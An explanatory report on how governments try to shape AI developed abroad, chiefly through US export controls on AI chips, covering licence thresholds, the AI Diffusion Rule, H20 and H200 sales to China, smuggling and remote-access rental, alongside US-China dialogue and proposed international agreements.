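# Foreign policy instruments for managing advanced AI: export controls, international dialogues and multilateral institutions

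## What can a government do about AI developed beyond its borders?

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. Governments regulate the AI that companies build or sell at home through statutes, courts and inspectors, but those powers mostly stop at the border. To influence AI developed abroad, a government has to use foreign policy, which offers three kinds of instrument. The first is denial, which means keeping other countries from getting the means to build the technology. Governments do this mostly through export controls, which are laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain users, without a government licence. The second is dialogue with rivals and partners about the risks. The third is institutions and agreements, in which states set up common bodies or accept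 common rules.

### Why governments look abroad

Much of the worry is about rivals. Advanced AI is dual-use, which means that it has both civilian and military uses: a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can look for them in an air-defence network too. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the chip controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022 as an attempt to slow an adversary's technology, and its military technology above all. The rivalry is largely between these two countries. In a sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on the AI supply chain, counts 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. (A count of releases gives every model the same weight, so it doesn't settle who has the best one.)

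Harm from AI can also cross borders. Sastry and colleagues point out that a pathogen design made with a model can circulate anywhere, and that thieves who copy a model can run it on fairly modest hardware in a country where the police will never look for it. Even a government with excellent domestic rules is therefore exposed to accidents and crimes in countries that have no such rules.

If one government makes its developers slow down and test more carefully while other governments do nothing, its developers lose ground to foreign competitors. The world becomes only slightly safer, because someone elsewhere builds the dangerous model a little later. So even a government that cares only about safety has reason to seek similar restraint from other governments before it acts, or at least soon after.

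### The instruments and what they are for

A current example of denial is a November 2026 rule on remote access from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces controls on dual-use exports. Remote access means using chips through a cloud service or a rented data centre without possessing them. US rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to close that route.

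Days later, on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a broader and vaguer statement quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. Bessent's television remark is weaker evidence of a commitment than a signed text would be.

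Institutions and agreements range from modest to drastic. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, which can inform governments but not bind them. At the drastic end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty whose members would monitor the production of AI chips. Among other dangers, it tries to guard against a country joining, building up its own chip industry, and then leaving.

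These instruments serve at least five aims: keeping a lead, slowing a rival, learning what others are doing, avoiding unintended conflict, and setting common limits. Keeping a lead and slowing a rival can call for opposite decisions about the same sale. Selling chips to a rival's companies earns money that the seller can spend on its next generation of chips, but it also speeds the rival up. Talks mostly help governments learn what others are doing and avoid unintended conflict, while agreements are the natural way to set common limits. But the same instrument can serve different aims, and export controls can also support common limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an international AI agreement, would have members track every new AI chip from the factory onwards and presume against any transfer to countries outside the agreement.

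The aims can also conflict. The US government was asking China for help with AI's dangers while trying to keep it from having much of the hardware. The November rule came out days before the Shenzhen meeting, where both sides promised more cooperation on AI, and China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures that same week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. One can argue that this is how bargaining works, and the newspaper's reading of Xi's unusual warmth gives that some support, since he had good reason to court a president who might stop further controls. But on that reading, the pressure made China eager to talk about chips, which doesn't show that it would be candid about the safety of its own models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump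 opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering, so American interest in cooperation is also limited.

### Why chips are the usual lever

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, measured in chips, operations per second or total operations. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors working together, and serving its users takes even more compute in total. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of roughly 20 million H100s. An earlier count of 15 million implied more than 10 gigawatts of electricity demand, about twice New York City's, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

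Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why a government can get a grip on compute when it can't on much else. Large installations are detectable: 20,000 H100s draw over 25 megawatts before cooling, and the buildings can cover several football fields. Chips are excludable, since computing power that one user is consuming isn't there for another, and whoever holds the chip can shut people out, if necessary by unplugging it. They are quantifiable, because officials can count them and read off their speed and memory. And very few companies make them. The same paper rates the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

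| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Governments have limited control over algorithms, data and talent, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. An algorithm is an idea, so anyone can copy it once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Data spreads in much the same way. Talented people have to cross borders, so visas offer some control, but nobody knows how to count talent properly, and free societies rightly hesitate to tell researchers where they may work.

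The "medium" rating for the excludability of trained models covers a wide range. A company can keep a model on its own servers and sell its answers. A developer can also publish a model's trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Such an open-weight model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. Akimitsu finds that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. That figure is a snapshot of one platform, but it illustrates well how much harder it is to control models coming in than processors going out, since customs officers can stop a shipment of processors but a downloaded model involves no physical shipment.

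Controls on chips have weaknesses, several of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Developers might learn to spread training over many smaller sites, or build underground. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. A single copy of a finished model needs little hardware to run, so chip controls do much more to limit who can develop frontier models, or serve them to millions, than to limit what any one user does with them.

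### Who makes the chips

The supply chain begins with design. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), large American companies do most of this work, led by Nvidia, with AMD and Broadcom behind it. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors specialised for AI. That figure is based on analysts' estimates, and it can hardly be a share of all existing computing power, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the chips that Google designs for itself at nearly 4 million H100 equivalents, around a fifth of the world total.

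Factories make chips by printing extremely fine patterns on silicon wafers. For the most advanced chips, they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Five firms hold about 70% of the wider market for chipmaking equipment.

Nvidia and its competitors own no factories for their advanced chips. They pay a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. TSMC's share of the contract market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, had 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover chips of every kind, including the cheap ones in cars and televisions. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips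 is higher, usually estimated at about 90%, though Akimitsu's figure (92% for Taiwan) comes from a 2021 source.

Manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside AI processors so that the processors don't have to wait for data. Three companies make HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market and Samsung had 33%, up from 15% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by SamMobile (2026). That leaves about 17% for Micron of the United States. China is a newcomer to memory, but its company CXMT increased its share of the market for ordinary DRAM, the type of memory chip from which HBM is built, from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit.

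The supply chain then spreads out across firms in Asia, the United States and Mexico, which assemble the chips into servers. Outsiders find this stage hard to trace. Ownership becomes concentrated again at the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, so it understates the compute Chinese developers can use.

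A step that so few firms or states control that they can deny it to others is a chokepoint. Akimitsu compares the steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the standard measure of concentration in competition law. One squares each participant's percentage share of the market and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores 4,174 using shares from 2025, or about 3,900 using newer ones. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000.

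The United States and its allies hold the advantages described so far, but China has the advantage further up the supply chain. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips require, and refines about 90% of rare earths. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, though it later suspended the ban. Akimitsu points out that if an input is a thousandth of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the product's cost by only a tenth of a percent, but losing the input stops production. The holder of a chokepoint therefore gets much more power from being able to refuse supply than from being able to charge more. Akimitsu also finds that the concentration in minerals comes from where countries built refineries rather than from geology, so other states could in principle build their own.

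### What the main players want

The United States wants the world to run on American AI hardware and wants to keep the best of it from China. BIS states both goals in the announcement of its November rule, and they conflict whenever a third country hosts Chinese customers. China wants an end to new controls and is building a supply chain that wouldn't need American permission. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on rated performance. China also presents itself as the party more willing to discuss common safety rules.

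The European Union buys most of its advanced AI from elsewhere and dislikes the dependence. It has funded chip factories and shared supercomputers, and it hopes its AI law will shape what foreign companies do. The United Kingdom wants its own computing capacity and a reputation as the place where governments work together on AI safety. Japan has long invested in public supercomputers. It also makes much of the world's chipmaking equipment, so it wants to protect its sales in China as well as its alliance with the United States.

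That problem is harder for the other chip-producing countries. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its chipmaking machines, and has to weigh Chinese orders against American requests to restrict sales. Taiwan's dominance in chip fabrication gives other countries a stake in its security, so Taiwan has a reason to limit how much of the industry moves abroad. South Korea's memory-chip makers sell to Nvidia, an American company, and also run factories in China.

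Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have capital and cheap energy, and want enough American chips to become computing centres. Developing countries mostly want access to the technology and some influence over the rules. Sastry and colleagues observe that a handful of governments, mostly in the Global North, shape the distribution of compute. The November rule, for example, requires licences for certain computing equipment bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

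Companies disagree about export controls. Chipmakers have been among the sharpest critics, because China is a large market and they depend on it for supplies. Cloud providers want to build and rent out data centres wherever there is power. Developers of frontier models compete with Chinese laboratories and need all the chips they can get, and some, including Anthropic, have lobbied for tighter controls.

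## How do export controls on AI chips work?

The United States controls exports of AI chips through licences. A company that wants to send a listed item to certain places or customers must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS publishes its rules in the Export Administration Regulations. Congress allows it to change them without first publishing a draft for comment, which is one reason the chip rules have changed so often since October 2022.

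Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell machines containing Nvidia H100s to a data-centre company in Malaysia that belongs to a group headquartered in Beijing. Even though the goods will never enter the United States, the server maker has to check whether US law applies, whether the chip is on the control list, where it is going, who will own and use it, for what purpose, and whether an exception covers the sale. If the sale needs a licence, how strictly BIS will review the application also matters.

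### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The version for advanced chips has two tests, one about how a factory made the chip and one about where the chip is going. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, a chip meets the first test in the original October 2022 version if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a foreign plant whose major components are themselves such products.

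TSMC uses American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of its chips, and chip designers use American software, so practically every advanced chip meets the first test. The second test was narrower at first and mainly covered goods bound for China. BIS extended it to the whole world in January 2025 and kept that scope when it revised the rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The H100s in the invented order therefore come under American law. (Foreign companies mostly comply because losing American machines, software and customers would cost them far more than losing a sale.)

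### Is the chip on the list?

BIS gives each kind of controlled item a number. Advanced chips are 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them are 4A090. Some servers belong under other numbers, for example because they also encrypt data, so BIS has added entries ending in ".z" for versions that contain a controlled chip.

Whether a chip belongs under 3A090 mostly depends on two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP), which measures computing power:

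TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The basic operation in AI computing is a multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of these operations per second, in trillions, added up over the whole chip. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. In practice, one can take the operations per second from a data sheet and multiply by the bit length. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that out. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same either way:

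1,979 × 8 = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

(Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. BIS doesn't count that shortcut.)

The second number relates computing power to the size of the silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

A die is a single piece of silicon. The applicable area includes only the dies that do the computing and use the three-dimensional transistors found in all recent advanced processors. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

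The thresholds appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip is controlled if it fits any row:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
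| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Without a limit on density, a designer could avoid the control by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so 3A090.a would cover it. A tenth of an H100 would fall outside 3A090.a because its TPP would be 1,583. The customer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which adds expense and reduces speed.

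Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as consumer chips, fall outside these two categories if their TPP is below 4,800.

Designers normally do this arithmetic, and a contract manufacturer might accept its customer's figures without checking them. BIS therefore requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a data-centre chip. An approved designer can rebut the presumption with a data sheet. It can also be rebutted by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion), provided the manufacturer or an approved packaging firm did the packaging.

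### Chips built to fit under the limits

The October 2022 test instead covered only chips that had the equivalent of at least 4,800 TPP and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, which Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* describes as an aggregate transfer rate. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), exactly the speed of the links on Nvidia's A100. Nvidia reduced the link speed to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100 and called it the H800. Slower links hamper training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but each chip kept its full computing power for AI.

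In October 2023, BIS dropped the transfer rate threshold and introduced one for performance density, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, below the limit of 2,400. Its die is 814 mm², which gives it a performance density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips with that TPP.

These are the values for the main chips, using Nvidia's specifications:

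| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Over the October 2022 limit? | Over the October 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
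| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's computing power, but its memory is faster. When a model generates an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and the processor spends much of its time waiting for them. The H20 is therefore poor for training a large model but fairly good for serving one to users. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 even though its memory is over 40% faster.

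It's a bit unfair to call these chips evasion, since Nvidia followed the rules as BIS had written them. Designers can build chips to stay within any published numerical limit, and BIS took about a year to change its first one.

### Where the chip is going, who gets it and what for

BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS treats Macau the same way. Advanced chips need a licence if they are going to any of these places or to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS lists over security and missile concerns. In November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS extended the requirement to five more countries, including Malaysia, and to the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions for American and preapproved companies. The invented order is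 going to Malaysia, so it needs a licence because of its destination alone.

Since November 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to export controlled AI chips anywhere in the world if the customer, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, a group that includes China). A supplier would therefore need a licence to ship these chips to a Chinese company's data centre in France. Without this rule, a Chinese company could have put its chips in a foreign subsidiary to avoid the controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) list the rule among the anti-circumvention measures that BIS adopted that autumn.

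Suppliers need a licence to sell to customers on the US Entity List, wherever those customers are and whoever owns them. The list names foreign companies, institutes and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy interests. A committee of several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will treat applications. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and attached a footnote that applies a foreign direct product rule to them. As a result, a foundry in Taiwan now needs a BIS licence to send them the chips they have designed. The Entity List can therefore cut a company off from suppliers in third countries as well as American ones.

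A sale can also need a licence if the chips will be used in weapons work, military intelligence, certain supercomputers or, since November 2026, data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. End-use controls generally depend on what the seller knows or has reason to know, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking how the chips will be used.

A licence exception is a standing permission to ship without applying for a licence. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, covers data-centre chips in the weaker category, 3A090.b, and chips in the stronger category that are not for data centres. The seller tells BIS about the shipment in advance and can go ahead unless BIS objects. An H100 is a data-centre chip in the stronger category, so it doesn't qualify.

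When BIS reviews a licence application under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can show why it should make an exception. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it can show a reason to refuse. In a case-by-case review, officials start with neither presumption. The eCFR's *Regional stability*, the US government's online text of the regulation as of June 2026, sets a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for any company with a Chinese parent, with one exception for buyers inside China. BIS would therefore almost certainly refuse an application from the Taiwanese server maker.

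### Memory and chipmaking machines

Keeping finished chips out of China would achieve little in the long run if Chinese factories could make equally good ones. In a press release on its October 2023 rules, BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability to both buy and make advanced chips.

In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Category 3A090.c now covers HBM that moves more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area. The control targets Chinese companies that can produce a decent processor but can't get the memory to go with it. HBM already inside a finished processor comes under the processor's own category, which is why Nvidia could put fast memory in the H20. The licence review policy depends on ownership. A Korean company's factory in China gets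 a presumption of approval for HBM, while a Chinese company gets a presumption of denial.

Chipmaking machines are harder to write rules for than chips. A finished chip adds a known amount of computing power, but an etching machine can produce chips for years, and the quality of those chips depends on the factory's skill and its other machines, so there is no equivalent of TPP for it. BIS lists machines by technical features, and the listed ones need a licence to go to any D:5 country or Macau. An end-use control can also cover unlisted equipment if a factory will use it to make advanced chips. For logic chips, the threshold is roughly the generation the industry calls 16 or 14 nanometres. An unlisted machine may therefore go without a licence to a factory that makes chips for washing machines, but needs one to go to a factory that makes AI processors.

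Chipmaking machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers for as long as they run. BIS also restricts many of these, and Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China even when all the items involved are foreign. Controls on machines can therefore hurt a factory that already has them, whereas controls on chips affect only future shipments, because a chip needs almost nothing from its maker after delivery. Machine controls work slowly, though, because existing machines don't stop immediately when a rule takes effect, and buyers who see a rule coming can stock up.

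The December 2024 package also added many entries to the Entity List. BIS marked some of them, mainly companies involved in advanced chipmaking, with another footnote that extends American authority to equipment from foreign suppliers. Countries that already control the same machines in the same way, as Japan and the Netherlands largely do, can get relief from some of these rules.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the confusion it left behind

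In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Until then, companies in many countries could buy H100s without a licence. The new rule required one worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the tiers in detail.

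The top tier had fewer than twenty members, including Japan, Taiwan and Britain, and companies there could buy chips under an exception. Most of the world, including Poland and Switzerland, fell into the middle tier, where each country could receive chips with a total TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 50,000 H100s, half as many as xAI had installed at one site in Memphis in 2024. A country whose government gave the US security assurances could receive up to twice that amount. The bottom tier consisted of the D:5 countries and Macau, which were still under a presumption of denial.

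Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept within limits on where they put their computing power. A company from the top tier could put no more than 25% of its computing power outside that tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

BIS also tried, for the first time, to control finished models. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of a closed model whose training took 10²⁶ operations or more. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models no more capable than the best open-weight model. Under an accompanying foreign direct product rule for weights, a model trained in Brazil on American chips would have been subject to American export controls, because BIS considered the chips a major component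 of the plant that made the model.

None of this took practical effect. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It left the text in the regulations until November 2026, when it formally rescinded it. In the meantime, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule and couldn't formally take effect until BIS had sent it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything, so the finding mostly added to the confusion.

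The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, as it applied to the most powerful chips, into the new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was no longer enforcing. This left unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could now buy H100s without a licence. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, published on 31 May 2026, BIS said it could not, because the 2023 requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and BIS had never stopped enforcing it. Operators of data centres that already had such chips could keep using them "until further notice".

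The move also changed what the government had to prove. The 2023 version applied only if the exporter knew who the chips were for. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) points out that the relocated version imposed strict liability, so an exporter could break the law without knowing that its customer had a Chinese parent. BIS had a sound textual argument for its interpretation, but it took a year to explain that interpretation to exporters.

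### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 was below every published threshold, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence until April 2025. BIS then told Nvidia by letter that the H20 and other chips with similar memory or link speeds needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS can require an individual company to get a licence for a particular export even if the item isn't on the list. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments.

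In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration said it would grant licences after all. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales in China. President Trump announced in December that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 there, with the government taking 25%.

BIS put the H200 decision into law with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review for chips with both a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. Unlike the earlier thresholds, these limits take account of memory bandwidth, the H20's great strength. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names,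 has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS may well have set the limits to include it. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, exceeds both limits.

Only shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify for case-by-case review, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must be shipped to the United States first. The Beijing group in the invented order could therefore get a case-by-case review for H200s it wants to use in China, but its Malaysian subsidiary would still face a presumption of denial.

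The total TPP of the chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the TPP of the same product that American customers have received since it went on sale. If those customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. The limit rises with each American sale, so a chip that has already sold well in the US starts with a large allowance. The seller must also certify that the exports won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from making similar or better chips for American users.

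An independent laboratory must then check every shipment in the United States before it leaves, though it can do so by testing a sample from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. It confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and amount of packaged memory don't exceed the figures in the seller's application.

The remaining conditions concern the customer. The seller must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own clients. It must also confirm that the chips aren't for military or weapons use and that no military user will get remote access. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The seller must also verify that the buyer won't pass on models trained on the chips to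 users not disclosed in the application.

Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. A laboratory in Texas can measure memory bandwidth, and anyone with the shipment records can check whether a seller has kept to the 50% limit. It is harder to verify who uses a data centre in Shenzhen, because the seller depends on what its customer tells it, and the customer may have good reasons not to reveal work for the Chinese military. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it doesn't explain how it would do this inside China.

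Officials can still refuse an application that meets every condition. But BIS expected the change in the starting point to add about 100 applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal isn't the default.

### Can the government take a share of the revenue?

One legal objection is that the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from any state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a harbour charge on exporters. The government had called the charge a fee for services, but the court treated it as a tax because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the exporter's use of the harbour. A payment of 15% of sales looks quite similar. Another objection is that the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

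The government's best reply is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay. That is not very convincing if the alternative was to get no licence, but the argument may never reach a court. The companies have the clearest right to sue, and they would rather keep 85% of their Chinese revenue than win a case and lose the licences. The administration's arrangement for the H200 is easier to defend in court. The January rule requires no payment, but its testing requirement brings the chips into the United States, and a proclamation from the same week put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips. Congress can authorise tariffs on imports, though one can still object that this one is an indirect export tax, since the chips enter the country only to leave it again.

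The policy objection applies to both versions. A payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, and there is little reason to restrict a chip that wouldn't be useful to it. A share of the proceeds also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that its officials are supposed to judge on security grounds. Allied governments, which the United States has asked to give up sales in China for security reasons, can reasonably ask why American companies may pay to resume theirs. Defenders answer that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and slows Huawei's growth, and that taxpayers may as well benefit. The point about dependence and Huawei is an argument for selling the chips, and the payment makes it no stronger or weaker.

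## How are chip controls evaded, and what is done about it?

A Chinese company that can't get a licence for advanced chips has two main ways around the controls. It can get chips that someone has bought in a country where sales are easier and smuggled into China, or it can rent chips located abroad and use them over the internet. Smuggling is a crime, but renting was mostly legal until November 2026, though BIS and the industry now disagree about how much of it was legal.

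### Smuggling

Nvidia sells most of its chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Smugglers typically use a buyer in a third country who claims to be the final user, then ship the servers onward with papers that name a false destination. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

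The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so its researchers relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports of particular deals. The estimate is good evidence that smuggling is more than a minor problem, but the range is too wide to show how large the problem is.

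Criminal cases give a firmer but much smaller number. By December 2025, US prosecutors had accused smuggling rings of trying to get more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips into China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that is four or five thousand chips. After a larger indictment in 2026, Nvidia dropped half of the Asian companies it had pre-approved as buyers. US officials believe that Chinese companies have obtained billions of dollars' worth of hardware, mostly through South-East Asia, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

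### Renting

Renting chips was legal because BIS didn't consider it an export. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In a rental, the chips stay where they are, and only the customer's data and results cross the border. Until November 2026, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. Malaysia wasn't one of the 40, so a Malaysian company could buy H100s without a licence and rent them to a company in Beijing.

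The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, has estimated that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes these figures from Nikkei Asia. These projections depend on how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad and how much they have at home, including smuggled chips, and nobody publishes either total.

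Chinese companies would have to rent a third as much computing power as they have at home for rented chips to make up a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's figures imply that they owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, so they would have to rent the equivalent of some 350,000. This calculation is very rough because Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and the dates don't match, but a single rental company is known to have bought chips on a scale that makes the estimate plausible.

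### The Megaspeed case

That company is Megaspeed International of Singapore, which rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, by Bloomberg's count from trade records, and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. At the prices used above, $4.6 billion would buy more than 100,000 chips.

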